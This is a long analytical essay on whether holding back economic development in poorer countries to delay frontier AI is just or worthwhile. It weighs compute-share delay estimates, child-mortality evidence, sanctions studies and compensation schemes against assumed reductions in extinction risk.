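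In a 2024 paper, Abungu and colleagues list six dangers that AI poses to the Global South. AI could damage economies, make wars more destructive, strengthen dictators, manipulate people and deepen the subordination of local cultures. It could also escape human control, with consequences as severe as extinction. They want everyone who cares about people in these countries to use whatever influence they have over how companies develop AI.

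Many countries have grown by using cheap labour to manufacture goods for export. If AI and robots can do this work cheaply in rich countries, companies may bring it home, and poorer countries may lose this route out of poverty. Delaying frontier AI could therefore benefit them by giving them more time to industrialise, but a broad restriction on their development would keep them from using that time. So someone can object on grounds of justice to holding back poorer countries and still want AI to slow down.

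Governments in the Global South emphasize access more. At a UN meeting for the Declaration's fortieth anniversary in September 2026, Egypt's prime minister, Mostafa Madbouly, called for technology transfer and an end to unilateral coercive measures that conflict with international law, as Sada El-Balad's *مدبولي* reports. The Tribune's *India affirms commitment to inclusive development, international cooperation, multilateral reform* reports that India supported early adoption of the covenant. A Burundian diplomat, speaking for the African Group, wanted governments to put the right into practice and stressed that development means more than economic growth, according to Zhang's (2026) *UN calls for renewed efforts to realize right to development*. China's representative opposed unilateral sanctions and extra tariffs, though China has an obvious interest in that position.

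These governments can pass General Assembly resolutions but cannot enforce them. In December 2025, the Assembly voted 127 to 14, with 38 abstentions, for a text urging action against unilateral economic coercion of developing countries, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Texts of Its Third, Second, Sixth Committees*. The American chip rule followed in November 2026.

### Extinction would kill the poor as well

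The strongest reply to all these arguments is that extinction would permanently end development in every poor country and leave no one to benefit from rights such as the right to clean water. If a restriction really prevented extinction, it would also save the people whose development it held back, and they might well be grateful to the government that imposed it.

This reply shows that people in poorer countries have as much reason as anyone to want the danger reduced, but it does much less to establish who should bear the burden of reducing it. If everyone in a leaking lifeboat will drown unless they throw some luggage overboard, the shared danger doesn't entitle the passengers with ten suitcases to throw out someone else's only bag. They would need to show that their own luggage couldn't be thrown out first, or that losing it wouldn't be enough.

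The reply also assumes that the restriction works. If it lowers the chance of extinction only very slightly, almost everyone it harms would have survived without it, and whether the reduction outweighs their losses depends on how one weighs lives against risk. The case for restricting development is weakest for the poorest countries, because they would lose the most and do the least frontier AI work.

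### Rights in an emergency

Hardly anyone thinks every right holds in all circumstances. Governments may, for example, close roads during a flood or keep people at home during an epidemic. Shue's theory can also allow such limits, because physical security is as basic as subsistence and extinction would destroy both. The theory can't settle every conflict between security and subsistence, however.

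Existing law offers a guide to when emergency measures are justified. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets a government suspend certain rights, but not the right to life, during a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation, and only as far as the situation strictly requires. A broad restriction on development would be hard to justify under this standard. Governments could limit frontier AI directly, so slowing a whole economy isn't strictly necessary. The restriction might also last for decades, whereas emergency powers should be temporary. And the rule is meant for a government that faces an emergency in its own country and must answer to its own people for its response. It doesn't allow one government to suspend the rights of people in another country.

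Article 20 of the draft covenant would be stricter still, allowing limits on the right to development only if they follow directly from lawful limits on other human rights.

Past emergencies also give some reason for caution. In the 1970s, many people feared that population growth could lead to disaster, and China introduced its one-child policy in 1979. Sen compared China with Kerala, where couples chose to have fewer children as women gained education and better health care. Between 1979 and 1991, the average number of children per woman fell from 2.8 to 2.0 in China and from 3.0 to 1.8 in Kerala, so the voluntary approach worked at least as well. AI may be different, since it could become dangerous long before slow social changes have any effect. But the comparison is still a reason not to assume that the harshest measure is the most effective.

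### Whether anyone could pay for lost industry

Compensation seems the obvious answer to the fairness complaint. If the whole world gains from a delay, rich countries could pay poorer ones for their losses. The draft covenant mentions special funds for disadvantaged countries, but only as an option for governments.

If a restriction cut growth from 6% to 4% a year in a country whose income per person is $2,000, income per person after 20 years would be about $4,400 instead of $6,400. For a country of 100 million people, that difference comes to around $200 billion a year by then, roughly what all rich governments gave in aid to the developing world in 2024. For countries with 3 billion people in total, it would be about $6 trillion a year. Even if the restriction then ended, each country would still be almost a third poorer than it would have been without it.

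Even unlimited money could not make up for some losses. Nobody can compensate people who die because a hospital opened too late. Workers and managers learn many skills only by working in factories, and governments learn to tax and regulate industry by doing it. Large payments from abroad can also push up the value of a country's currency, which makes its exports more expensive and holds its manufacturers back further. Money paid to a government may also never reach the people who lost out, such as a woman who would have had a job in a garment factory.

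Good compensation would also defeat the purpose of a broad restriction. A sensible government would spend the money on schools, roads and power stations, and the economy would grow again. To prevent this, the restricting countries would have to insist that the money be spent only on consumption, such as food and imported medicine. They would then be paying a country to stay dependent on them, which is close to the situation that the right to development was meant to end.

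Poorer countries would also have little reason to believe a promise of decades of payments. In 1970, the UN General Assembly set a target for rich countries to give 0.7% of their national income in aid, and most have never reached it. According to the UN's record of the December 2025 votes, the American representative complained of a "perverse donor–recipient industrial complex". Mussi points out that even the draft covenant contains no explicit duty to transfer resources. A country that gave up its industry would also lose much of its power to insist on payment.

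Better terms could reduce this problem. The restricting countries could pay several years in advance into a fund outside their control, and the restriction could end automatically if they missed a payment. They could also make the scheme voluntary, which would be the best test of whether the compensation was adequate. A few governments might hold out for more than their losses, but if most of them refused, the most likely explanation would be that the offer was too low.

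Poorer countries currently have no claim on the wealth that some people hope safe AI will create, even if there is one day enough of it to repay everyone. Abungu and colleagues expect most of it to go elsewhere. Many of the people harmed by the restrictions would also die before it arrived.

Compensation is much more realistic for a narrow restriction. CIMB's worst case for Malaysia is a loss of roughly $1 billion. The governments behind a restriction could afford to cover that loss, or could give hospitals and universities free access to supervised computing in place of their own chips. This wouldn't undermine the policy, because a clinic that uses AI to read scans doesn't bring more dangerous systems closer. The poorest countries buy hardly any advanced chips, so they would need very little compensation at first.

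## How much delay restricting poorer countries would buy

If powerful AI is only a few years away, restricting economic development in poorer countries would probably delay it by hours or days. If it is thirty years away, the delay might be several months. These rough estimates are low because poorer countries supply very little of what goes into frontier AI, and a restriction would remove only part of that.

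### Where the inputs come from

The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI*, partly from customs records, that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for everyone else, much of it in rich countries or in places like Malaysia. India has about 1.6% of the world total, according to a Hindi-language explainer by the news site ABP Live. All the other poorer countries together probably have less than 1%, and very little of that goes into frontier AI. A chart by Poleg, based on Epoch AI's list of notable models, shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used to train frontier systems.

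The spending is just as hard for a poor country to match. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will invest about $775 billion in 2026, nearly twice the GDP of Pakistan, a country of about 250 million people. Goldman Sachs put the comparable figure for China's largest technology companies at about $102 billion, according to Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) expects companies and governments worldwide to spend almost $1 trillion on data centres this year.

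Developing countries supply about half of all AI hardware exports, according to a World Bank finding reported in Ekonomist's *Yapay zekanın güç deposu veri merkezleri*. But the leading exporters among them are China, Mexico, Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand. Only Vietnam is close to the World Bank's lower-middle-income category, and it plays a small part in the industry. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 positions that a country could occupy. It links Vietnamese companies to one position and Vietnamese territory to four, including chip assembly and testing. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

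Minerals are the one input that some very poor countries dominate. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mined 52% of the world's tantalum in 2025, and Rwanda and Nigeria mined about 16% each. Manufacturers use tantalum in capacitors, components that store electric charge. China has a far stronger position in other minerals, mining 69% of the world's rare earths and producing 99% of its gallium.

But slower development wouldn't stop the mining. A country with little industry is more likely to sell its ore unprocessed, as Guinea does with bauxite, which yields gallium as a by-product. Guinea sent more than four fifths of its bauxite exports to China in 2022. Cutting off tantalum would require an embargo, and manufacturers could respond by using capacitors made without tantalum or by paying mines in Brazil and Australia to produce more.

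Workers in some poorer countries also label data, for example by tagging a photograph as a picture of a car. Their share of the work is hard to estimate because AI companies often hire them through contractors. But contractors can quickly move this work to another country.

### India's engineers and data centres

India is poorer than any other country with a large role in AI research. *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, covers more than 10,000 researchers with papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2025. Of these researchers, 57% took their first degree in China and 13% in the United States, which is a good but imperfect guide to where they were born. China employed 41% of them and the United States 34%.

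According to the Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race*, 411 people in the sample, or 4%, earned their first degree in India, and only about a tenth of them now work there. The sample has too many academics and too few people from companies, so it may understate India's contribution to commercial AI. A broader count in the World Bank report, which excludes China, ranks India second, with about 50,000 leading AI authors and inventors compared with 220,000 in the United States.

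Slower growth in India probably wouldn't deprive American companies of these people any time soon, since most of the best have already left. According to the World Bank, India had a net loss of about 200 leading authors and inventors a month on average between 2011 and 2024, while the United States gained almost as many. A weaker Indian economy would give more of those who remain a reason to leave. Worse schools and universities would eventually reduce the number of graduates, but a student who starts a first degree in 2027 might not finish a doctorate until 2036.

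Indian data centres are growing faster than Indian research. Mint's *The great compute buildout* cites a Boston Consulting Group forecast that the country's data centre capacity will rise from 1.5 gigawatts in 2025 to between 6 and 8 gigawatts by 2030. But Microsoft, Google and Amazon are building much of this capacity and could put at least some of the chips in other countries. Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?* finds that India is adding AI computing power faster than it can use it, even at subsidised prices.

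### Turning a lost share into a delay

Suppose that AI progress depends on an input that grows by a factor g every year, and that a restriction removes a fraction f of it. The world then has 1 − f of what it would have had, and catches up once growth has multiplied the remainder by 1/(1 − f). The delay in years is therefore

ln(1/(1 − f)) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the world loses half its chips, for instance, the remainder has to double. At a growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, this takes about nine months.

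The figure of 2.5 comes from Epoch AI's *AI chips* and is the growth since 2024 in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that total capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The last column below shows what would happen if growth slowed sharply.

| Share of input lost | Delay if it grows 2.5-fold a year | 3.3-fold a year | 20% a year |
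|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2 days | 1.5 days | 10 days |
| 5% | 20 days | 16 days | 3.4 months |
| 15% | 65 days | 50 days | 11 months |
| 50% | 9 months | 7 months | 3.8 years |

On the 2.5-fold figure, losing India's entire 1.6% of computing power would delay AI by about six days.

The formula assumes that progress tracks this one input, that nobody replaces the loss and that growth continues at the same rate. The second assumption probably makes the delay look too long. Epoch AI points out that customers other than the leading AI companies use much of the world's AI computing power, and that Anthropic and OpenAI have been increasing their share. If 5% of the chips disappeared, the leading companies could outbid other customers for the rest and hardly slow down. This will be harder if they come to use most of the world's chips.

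The third assumption could be wrong in the other direction. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth is slowing further, though they are not statistically significant. A restriction might also reduce the growth rate rather than remove a fixed share once. If growth fell from 2.5-fold to 2.45-fold a year, a level of computing power that would have taken five years to reach would take about 41 days longer.

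Researchers are also an input to AI progress, and their numbers grow more slowly than computing power, so losing a given share of them would cause a longer delay. The number of NeurIPS authors rose from 9,617 in 2022 to 25,677 in 2025, or about 39% a year. If progress depended only on researchers, losing every researcher whose first degree was from India would delay it by about a month and a half. If it depended equally on researchers and computing power (as the square root of their product), the delay would be about 12 days.

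### Burundi and China

Someone who worries that development speeds up AI can point to China, which was also very poor in 1990. Its growth paid for the universities that now train more than half of the researchers in the NeurIPS sample, and for companies that build some of the world's best AI systems. By the same arithmetic, AI would be about two and a half years further away if none of those researchers had entered the field or been replaced, and if progress depended on researchers alone. If progress depended equally on computing power, and China's 10% share of that had also disappeared, the delay would be about nine months. Both figures are probably too high, since other people would have filled many of the jobs. Even so, development in a poor country can sometimes bring AI noticeably sooner.

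Burundi's entire economy, on the other hand, produces a few billion dollars a year, less than the five big American companies invest in a week. Whether it grows by 2% or 6% has no measurable effect on frontier AI. Most poorer countries are closer to Burundi than to China in this respect. China had more than a billion people, a government determined to build up science and industry, and several decades of very fast growth. India is the only poorer country with a comparable population.

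Even with a list of large countries, it would have been hard to choose the right target in advance. India had a slightly higher income per person than China in 1990, so a foreign government that wanted to delay AI might have held back India and achieved almost nothing.

### Industrialisation takes longer than the forecasts allow

According to several forecasts published in November 2026, AI will outdo human researchers within a few years. Hardly any country could industrialise in that time, so restrictions would prevent very little development. The World Bank report gives Malaysia as an example of how a country moves up the chip industry. Malaysian workers spent decades assembling, testing and packaging chips, and later making older types, before the company SkyeChip launched the country's first advanced AI chip in August 2025.

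The World Bank (2026) thinks that AI could help developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, if governments quickly improve power supplies, internet access, skills and institutions. Even on that hopeful view, most of the results would arrive in the 2030s, after the AI that these forecasters expect. This development would also depend on AI, so the AI would have to come first.

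A restriction wouldn't immediately remove a country's whole contribution, either. Suppose that poorer countries, including India, supply 2% of the world's AI computing power and that a broad restriction cuts their economic growth from 6% a year to 4%. After three years, their economies would be about 5.5% smaller than without it. If their computing power shrank in proportion, the world would have about 0.1% less of it, and frontier AI would arrive about 11 hours later.

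Every number in that calculation is debatable, but even a delay a hundred times longer would last about a month and a half.

### If AI takes thirty years

The forecasts may be wrong. AI forecasts often have been, though many recent ones underestimated progress. If thirty years remained, poorer countries would have time to become much more important. If India's income per person grew 6% a year, it would reach today's high-income level in a little under thirty years. Growth in computing power would also have to slow, because growing 2.5-fold a year for thirty years would multiply it almost a trillion times.

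Suppose the world's computing power grows by an average of 20% a year for thirty years, and poorer countries would otherwise supply 15% of it by the end. If their economies grew 4% a year instead of 6% over that period, they would end up 44% smaller, so the world would have about 6.5% less computing power. That would delay AI by a little over four months. If poorer countries would otherwise have supplied 30%, the delay would be about nine months.

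A delay of several months could matter if it came when developers were about to release a dangerous system and safety researchers knew how to use the time. This delay would be spread over three decades. In the first case above, safety researchers would have about 364 months to finish their work instead of 360. Slower growth might also keep some people in the restricted countries from becoming safety researchers.

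A longer timeline also makes the decision less urgent. A government that feared India would become a leading AI developer in 2050 could wait to see whether this was happening and, if so, try to limit India's supply of chips. That policy would have many of the problems of today's export controls, but it wouldn't require decades of slower growth across the whole Indian economy.

### How the effect could be larger

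Exceptional researchers may contribute far out of proportion to their numbers. If a few dozen people make most of the important discoveries, one of them could be a child in Lagos or Dhaka who will only get a good education if the country keeps growing. The number of such researchers may also grow much more slowly than the number of conference papers. If it grows by 10% a year, losing India's 4% would delay AI by about five months, again assuming that progress depended on nothing else. But a broad restriction would also hold back children who would have become great safety researchers or doctors.

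Restricting poorer countries could also slow AI by reducing its future customers, because investors pay for chips today in the expectation of revenue later. India has more than 100 million ChatGPT users, about a tenth of the world total, although they probably spend much less per person than Americans. If investors expected 5% of future AI revenue to come from poorer countries, and bought 5% fewer chips because of a restriction, the delay would be about 20 days. This effect could come sooner than the effect on talent, because investors can react to a restriction before it has made anyone poorer.

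New competitors might make the leading companies hurry and, as Tomasik feared, make an agreement to slow down harder to reach. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security that the number of state-backed AI projects outside the United States and China grew fivefold between 2024 and 2025. The article's examples of countries supporting their own AI industries are India, Japan and Singapore, and only India is a poorer country. By another estimate in the article, Europe might need almost $600 billion over a decade to become independent in AI and cloud computing. Few poorer countries could afford to compete at that cost, with or without a restriction.

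### How a restriction could speed AI up

A restriction could easily speed up AI more than it slows it down. Companies in rich countries employ many people in poorer ones to enter data, answer customers' questions and transcribe recordings, and the World Bank notes that AI is well suited to all of these jobs. If a restriction made it harder to hire people in Bangalore or Dhaka, those companies would have more reason to pay for AI, and AI companies would have more money to spend on chips.

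Retaliation might add to the delay. China has limited sales of rare earth minerals to the United States during their dispute over chips, and the Congolese government could similarly limit sales of tantalum. A serious shortage might slow AI more than the original restriction, at least until manufacturers found substitutes.

Rivalry between the United States and China is probably a bigger risk. According to a Lowy Institute report quoted in Hindustan Times' *How Nvidia, Huang fit into US-China AI race*, American restrictions have spurred Chinese companies to innovate around them. In May 2026, for example, Huawei announced a way to fit more transistors on a chip without making each one smaller. Most poorer countries have no company like Huawei, but they could turn to a country that has one. The United States and China are already competing for partners, through the American Pax Silica alliance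 and China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. If one of them held back poorer countries, the other could offer those countries factories and data centres in return for their support, and both powers might spend more on AI as the rivalry grew.

Companies could cancel the effect of losing 0.5% of the world's AI computing power by buying about 0.5% more. If chips account for a constant share of data-centre spending, that would cost around $5 billion, which the industry now spends in about two days.

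## What slower development costs in lives

Young children would probably suffer most if a poor country developed more slowly. Their families would have less to spend on food and clean water, and their government less to spend on clinics and vaccines. In 1990, 114 of every 1,000 babies in the poorest quarter of countries died before their first birthday, compared with nine in the richest quarter. It is harder to work out how much of that difference comes from income itself.

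### How much income matters

Rich countries might have healthier children because wealth improves health, but healthy workers also earn more, and something else, such as good government, might improve both health and income. Pritchett and Summers (1996) tried to separate these explanations in *Wealthier is Healthier*. They looked at changes within 58 developing countries over five-year intervals between 1960 and 1985, which removes the influence of anything that stays the same in a country, such as its climate.

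A 1% rise in income goes with an estimated 0.24% fall in infant mortality, or 0.19% after allowing for schooling. A plain comparison between richer and poorer countries gives a fall of 0.71%, so most of the apparent effect of income comes from other differences between the countries.

To rule out healthier children as the cause of the growth, they also looked at income changes with an outside cause. When the world price of a country's exports drops, for example, the country's income falls for reasons unrelated to its babies' health. Export prices alone gave a large but very imprecise estimate. Combining them with investment rates and a measure of exchange-rate distortion gave an estimate of −0.29. Investment is a weaker test than export prices, since a competent government may both attract investors and vaccinate children.

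The effect seems to grow with time. In a larger sample, the elasticity was −0.15 over five years and about −0.35 over twenty. Controlling for schooling reduced the twenty-year figure to −0.20. A figure of −0.3 is therefore reasonable for a restriction lasting two decades, especially since a country that stays poor also builds fewer schools.

Pritchett and Summers estimated that about 650,000 to 1.3 million fewer children under five would have died in 1990 if developing countries other than China and India had grown as fast in the 1980s as in the previous two decades. They warned that anyone who wants to slow growth in the developing world has to face the effect on children's health, unless something fairly dramatic offsets it.

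Later research mostly points the same way. Cardona, Millward and colleagues (2022), in *Estimated impact of the 2020 economic downturn on under-5 mortality*, modelled 129 low- and middle-income countries and found that downturns raise child mortality. *Does the Health Kuznets Curve hypothesis hold for Saudi Arabia?* describes a review in which more than 60% of 18 eligible studies found that growth improves health. But Baird, Friedman and Schady (2012), in *Aggregate Income Shocks and Infant Mortality in the Developing World*, called the causal effect controversial.

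### Clinics, schools and the sceptics

The economist Angus Deaton, one of the best-known sceptics, accepts in *Global Patterns of Income and Health* that growth is the key to reducing poverty but finds no evidence that it improves health automatically. Child mortality falls by a larger percentage in countries that grow faster, but the relationship vanishes when the fall is measured in deaths per 1,000 births. A drop from 160 to 120 is a smaller percentage than a drop from 40 to 20, but it saves twice as many children for the same number of births. Fast-growing countries may simply have started with lower mortality, perhaps because they already had better schools and institutions.

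Women's education is a strong rival explanation. *Sharp drop in under-five mortality and associated factors in Burkina Faso* cites an analysis of 915 censuses and surveys in which Gakidou and colleagues attributed 51% of the fall in under-five mortality between 1970 and 2009 to women's education. Pritchett and Summers' own data also contain exceptions. Between 1960 and 1990, infant mortality fell by 72% in Sri Lanka, where income per person grew by about half, but by only 50% in Brazil, where it almost tripled.

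Cuba is another country that achieved a lot without much money. *Long-Term Health and Human Capital Effects of Universal Health Care* (2026) compares it with a "synthetic Cuba", a weighted mixture of countries that closely matched its record before it introduced universal health care. After the reform, life expectancy rose higher in the real Cuba than in the synthetic one. But the gap shrank after the Soviet Union's collapse brought down the Cuban economy, so even a very good health system depends partly on the economy.

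This fits Sen's evidence that a country can stay fairly poor and still save many lives if its government spends well. But any lives saved would be due to the public health programme, not the restriction, because the country could have had both the programme and the growth.

Whether an economy grows more slowly or shrinks may also matter. *Mortality rate, carbon emissions, renewable energy and per capita income nexus* cites Nishiyama's finding that shrinking economies raise infant mortality strongly, while growing economies lower it only weakly. If so, holding a country's growth to 2% would cause fewer deaths than the elasticities imply, and pushing it into recession would cause more.

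### Ten countries over twenty years

In a hypothetical country of 100 million people with 3 million births a year, a restriction cuts growth in income per person from 5% to 2% a year for 20 years. At the end, income per person is 44% lower than it would have been (1.02^20 / 1.05^20 ≈ 0.56).

If infant mortality would have fallen to 42 per 1,000 births by then without the restriction, an elasticity of −0.3 puts it at 42 × 0.56^(−0.3), or about 50, under the restriction. Eight more deaths per 1,000 births means 24,000 more infant deaths in the final year. If the gap grows steadily from zero, the average is 12,000 a year, or 240,000 over the whole period. Ten such countries, with a billion people between them, would lose about 2.4 million more infants.

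| Elasticity | Infant deaths per 1,000 births in year 20 | Extra deaths in year 20 | Extra deaths over 20 years | In ten such countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 44.5 | 7,500 | 75,000 | 0.75 million |
| −0.2 | 47.2 | 15,500 | 155,000 | 1.5 million |
| −0.3 | 50.0 | 24,000 | 240,000 | 2.4 million |
| −0.4 | 53.0 | 33,000 | 330,000 | 3.3 million |

Even someone who thinks that Pritchett and Summers overstated the effect threefold should therefore expect hundreds of thousands of deaths.

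*Determinants of under-five mortality in Africa* allows a rough check by a different method. At low incomes, an extra $1,000 per person is associated with about seven fewer deaths of children under five per 1,000 births, and the association weakens as countries get richer. If the country in the example starts at $2,000 per person, the restriction leaves it with about $3,000 instead of $5,300. The study's equation implies about ten more deaths per 1,000 births at the lower income. That is close to the result above, though the study also covers older children and shows only a correlation between income and mortality.

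The example leaves out many deaths. In Pritchett and Summers' simulations, counting all children under five raised the number of lives at stake by about 60%, although the increase would probably be smaller today. The example also leaves out adults, for whom the evidence is weaker. Some causes of adult death, such as road accidents and smoking, may become more common as incomes rise. Poorer countries also tend to have more births, so more babies would be at risk. And the extra deaths would continue beyond 20 years, until the country caught up.

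Other omissions make the example too pessimistic. Very few countries grow by 5% per person for two decades, so a typical country would lose less growth. Foreign donors might send more vaccines, or the government might move money from roads to clinics. New medical knowledge also saves lives at any level of income. Pritchett and Summers found that infant mortality fell by about 5% every five years after accounting for income and schooling.

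### Deaths under sanctions

A restriction that blocked trade or finance could also kill people in ways that income doesn't measure. The closest evidence comes from sanctions, which governments usually impose to punish or change another government. Researchers have argued about how sanctions affect children since at least the dispute over Iraq in the 1990s.

*Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality* (Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot, 2025) covers 152 countries between 1971 and 2021. It estimates that sanctions imposed by the United States or the European Union without the UN caused about 564,000 deaths a year between 2012 and 2021 (95% confidence interval 368,000 to 761,000). That is 3.6% of all deaths in the sanctioned countries, and similar to some estimates of how many people die in wars. Children under five made up about half of the deaths from all sanctions since 1970.

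Countries under economic sanctions differ from others in many ways, so the researchers gave more weight to the unsanctioned countries that resembled them most. They also found that infant mortality was not unusually high before sanctions began, but was about 6% higher in the first three years and more than 10% higher from the seventh year.

They also ran a test using votes in the UN General Assembly. The United States and the EU are less likely to sanction governments that vote as they do, and a country's votes have no obvious direct effect on its babies' health. For sanctions imposed without the UN, they found a clear effect on newborns and infants in this test, but not on older groups. The estimate for all ages therefore depends mainly on the comparison with similar countries, which can't correct for unmeasured differences.

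The researchers also controlled for income per person, so their estimate should mostly reflect other harms, such as shortages of imported medicine. It probably misses some deaths that sanctions cause by making countries poorer. A broad restriction imposed through a trade embargo could cause both kinds of harm.

Other health researchers accept that sanctions are harmful but point to conflicting evidence. Rodríguez and colleagues detected no effect from UN sanctions. Sajadi, Moradi-Lakeh and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond national resilience*, note that an earlier study by Gutmann and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with UN sanctions reducing life expectancy more than American ones. Majdzadeh (2026), in *Life expectancy is a late signal of sanctions-related harm*, adds that Iran has faced some of the world's heaviest sanctions without any clear break in its life expectancy. Majdzadeh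 suspects that families and the health system absorbed much of the damage, for example by paying more for scarce medicines.

A more basic problem is that governments often sanction countries already in crisis, as they did with Venezuela. Santos, Morales-Arilla and Partipilo Cornielles argue that most of the fall in Venezuelan incomes came before the sanctions, and that the decline didn't speed up afterwards. Rodríguez (2026), in *The Role of Sanctions in Venezuela's Collapse*, replies that both claims are false and that the argument leaves out oil prices. In *On the implausibility of the benign sanctions hypothesis* (2026), he also objects to the claim that sanctions left Venezuelans better off, arguing that it holds only if the country would otherwise have suffered by far the largest economic collapse ever documented. He is not a neutral party, since he directs a non-profit called Oil for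 Venezuela and has been an expert witness in lawsuits involving the country.

The estimate of 564,000 deaths from sanctions is much less certain than its confidence interval suggests, though none of this shows that sanctions cause no deaths. It is also a poor guide to what would happen in a country that was growing normally when a restriction began.

Cutting off aid can also be deadly, even though it is only a refusal to help. Stanford researchers found that aid suspensions lasting at least five years can cancel 29% of a poor country's progress against infant mortality and 64% of its progress against deaths in pregnancy and childbirth (Stanford, 2025).

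### Why factories matter

Losing industry would probably do more lasting harm than losing the same amount of income to a few bad harvests. Suppose every worker in a country produces $1,000 a year on a farm. If a fifth of them move to factories where each produces $4,000, average output rises by 60% without any new invention. The factories can also sell abroad, so their sales don't depend on local people becoming rich enough to buy what they make.

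Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) calls manufacturing the most reliable historical route to sustained growth. Factory productivity tends to catch up with that of the richest countries even where institutions are bad, while productivity in farming and most services doesn't catch up in the same way.

Clothing manufacturing has usually been the first step in industrializing, because it needs many workers and only simple machines. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* points out that countries that industrialized later have developed faster, Korea faster than Japan and China faster than Korea. Latecomers could import machinery and expertise that earlier countries had to develop for themselves. A broad restriction might well block those imports.

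This route was already narrowing before modern AI. According to Rethink Priorities, many people leaving farms now go into informal services instead of factories, and a fairly small number of formal firms account for most of the recent catch-up in manufacturing. AI and robots could narrow the route further, and they threaten the obvious alternatives, such as call centres and basic programming.

Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, warn that some countries could end up poorer in absolute terms. They consider a country that exports raw materials and receives 20% of world output in return. If new technology needs fewer raw materials and that share falls to 15%, world output has to grow by a third for the country's income to recover. Rich countries could afford to compensate it, but there is no world government to make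 them do so.

But robots may take a long time to undercut the cheapest workers. One reader of *We may miss the sweatshops* asked what evidence there was that a robot would soon make clothes more cheaply than someone in a very poor country. The article acknowledges that cheap AI tools might help poor countries build industries that sell mainly to their own people. Korinek and Stiglitz also suggest relying more on farming and services.

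If AI does close this route to industrialisation, a restriction prevents less growth than the example above assumes. Suppose AI would have ended the fast growth after ten years anyway. The gap in infant mortality would then stop widening after ten years, and the restriction would cause about 180,000 additional infant deaths over 20 years instead of 240,000. But the country would have lost its last ten years of easy access to export markets, and might never get another chance to industrialise in the same way.

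### Coming late to AI

A country that stayed poor would also be slower to use AI. People can download a chatbot almost anywhere, but running farms and factories with AI takes machines, reliable electricity and managers who can reorganise a business. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot that costs $50,000 a year to run. It saves money if it replaces a worker in Seattle who earns $65,000, but not one in Lilongwe, Malawi, who earns $2,000.

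The post includes a model in which AI and robots take over every economic task in the leading economies within 15 years, raising their growth from 2% a year to 18%. Developing countries get the same boost ten years later. The model compares their incomes with what they would have been without the lag. Once both paths have the full boost, the ratio between them is

e^(B × D)

where B is the boost to the growth rate and D is the lag in years. With a boost of 16 percentage points and a lag of ten years, this is e^1.6, or almost 5. After 25 years, people in developing countries have about a fifth of the income they would have had if they had adopted AI immediately.

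The model covers 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China, including some fairly well-off ones such as Brazil. In the model, the total loss of income is about $1.2 quadrillion in present value, more than ten times the world's annual output. Coefficient Giving considers this loss as bad as 1.86 billion deaths, and values each year of faster adoption at 115 million lives. These figures come from counting a 1% income gain for 6,600 people for a year as equal to saving one life, and are not forecasts of deaths.

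The assumptions are extreme, and the results depend heavily on them. If machines take over only half of the tasks that people now do, growth in the leading economies reaches 7.7%, and the lag leaves incomes 43% lower rather than 80% lower. The model also leaves out trade, migration and any later catch-up by poor countries. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026), the technical note that accompanies the post, calls the central number "too fragile for a literal bet". Still, the note makes a good case that even a modest lag greatly reduces incomes when the leading economies are growing fast.

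It also gives a formula for the lag, which depends on the cost of machines relative to wages. If the cost of machines halves every three years, a country where they cost ten times as much relative to wages as in the leading economies will adopt them about ten years later. In the example of the restricted country, wages might end up 44% lower than they would have been, which would add about two and a half years to the lag if nothing else changed. With the model's boost of 16 percentage points, the extra wait would eventually leave income a further third lower. The effect on the lag could be smaller, because workers on lower wages often produce less. But the country would probably also have a worse electricity supply and fewer factories in which to install the machines, which would lengthen the lag.

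At an elasticity of −0.3, losing another third of its income would raise the country's infant mortality by about 13%. AI could weaken the link between income and mortality by making medicine much cheaper. Rethink Priorities suggests that AI could speed up the search for treatments for neglected tropical diseases, which cause roughly 12% of the world's disease burden but receive less than 1% of research spending. But new drugs would still have to reach patients, and the country would have fewer clinics to deliver them after 20 years under a restriction.

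## Whether the risk averted could justify the harm

In the mortality example, restricting ten countries caused 2.4 million infant deaths over 20 years. Someone who accepts that figure could still defend the restriction if it saved more people by making human extinction less likely. Nobody knows how much a year of delay would reduce the risk of extinction. One percentage point is a convenient starting assumption, but it is generous compared with GiveWell's rough estimate of an eighth of a point.

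### How long a delay would pay for itself

About 8.2 billion people are alive today, so lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves an expected 82 million lives. If a year of delay lowers it by that much, a restriction that causes 2.4 million deaths has to delay AI by about 11 days (2.4/82 of a year) to save as many lives as it takes.

If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, delaying AI by 11 days requires cutting the world's inputs to AI by about 2.6%. If the ten countries supply only 0.5%, losing all of it delays AI by two days and saves about 450,000 expected lives, less than a fifth of the number of infants who die. The restriction would also only make these countries 44% poorer, not remove them from the world economy. If their contribution to AI shrank in proportion, they would have to supply about 6% of the inputs for the expected lives saved to equal the infant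 deaths. All poorer countries together, including India, probably have less than half that share of the world's AI computing power.

The answer changes a lot with the assumed benefit of delay:

| Fall in extinction risk per year of delay | Delay needed to break even | Share of AI inputs the world must lose |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 107 days | 24% |
| 0.5 points | 21 days | 5.2% |
| 1 point | 11 days | 2.6% |
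| 5 points | 2 days | 0.5% |

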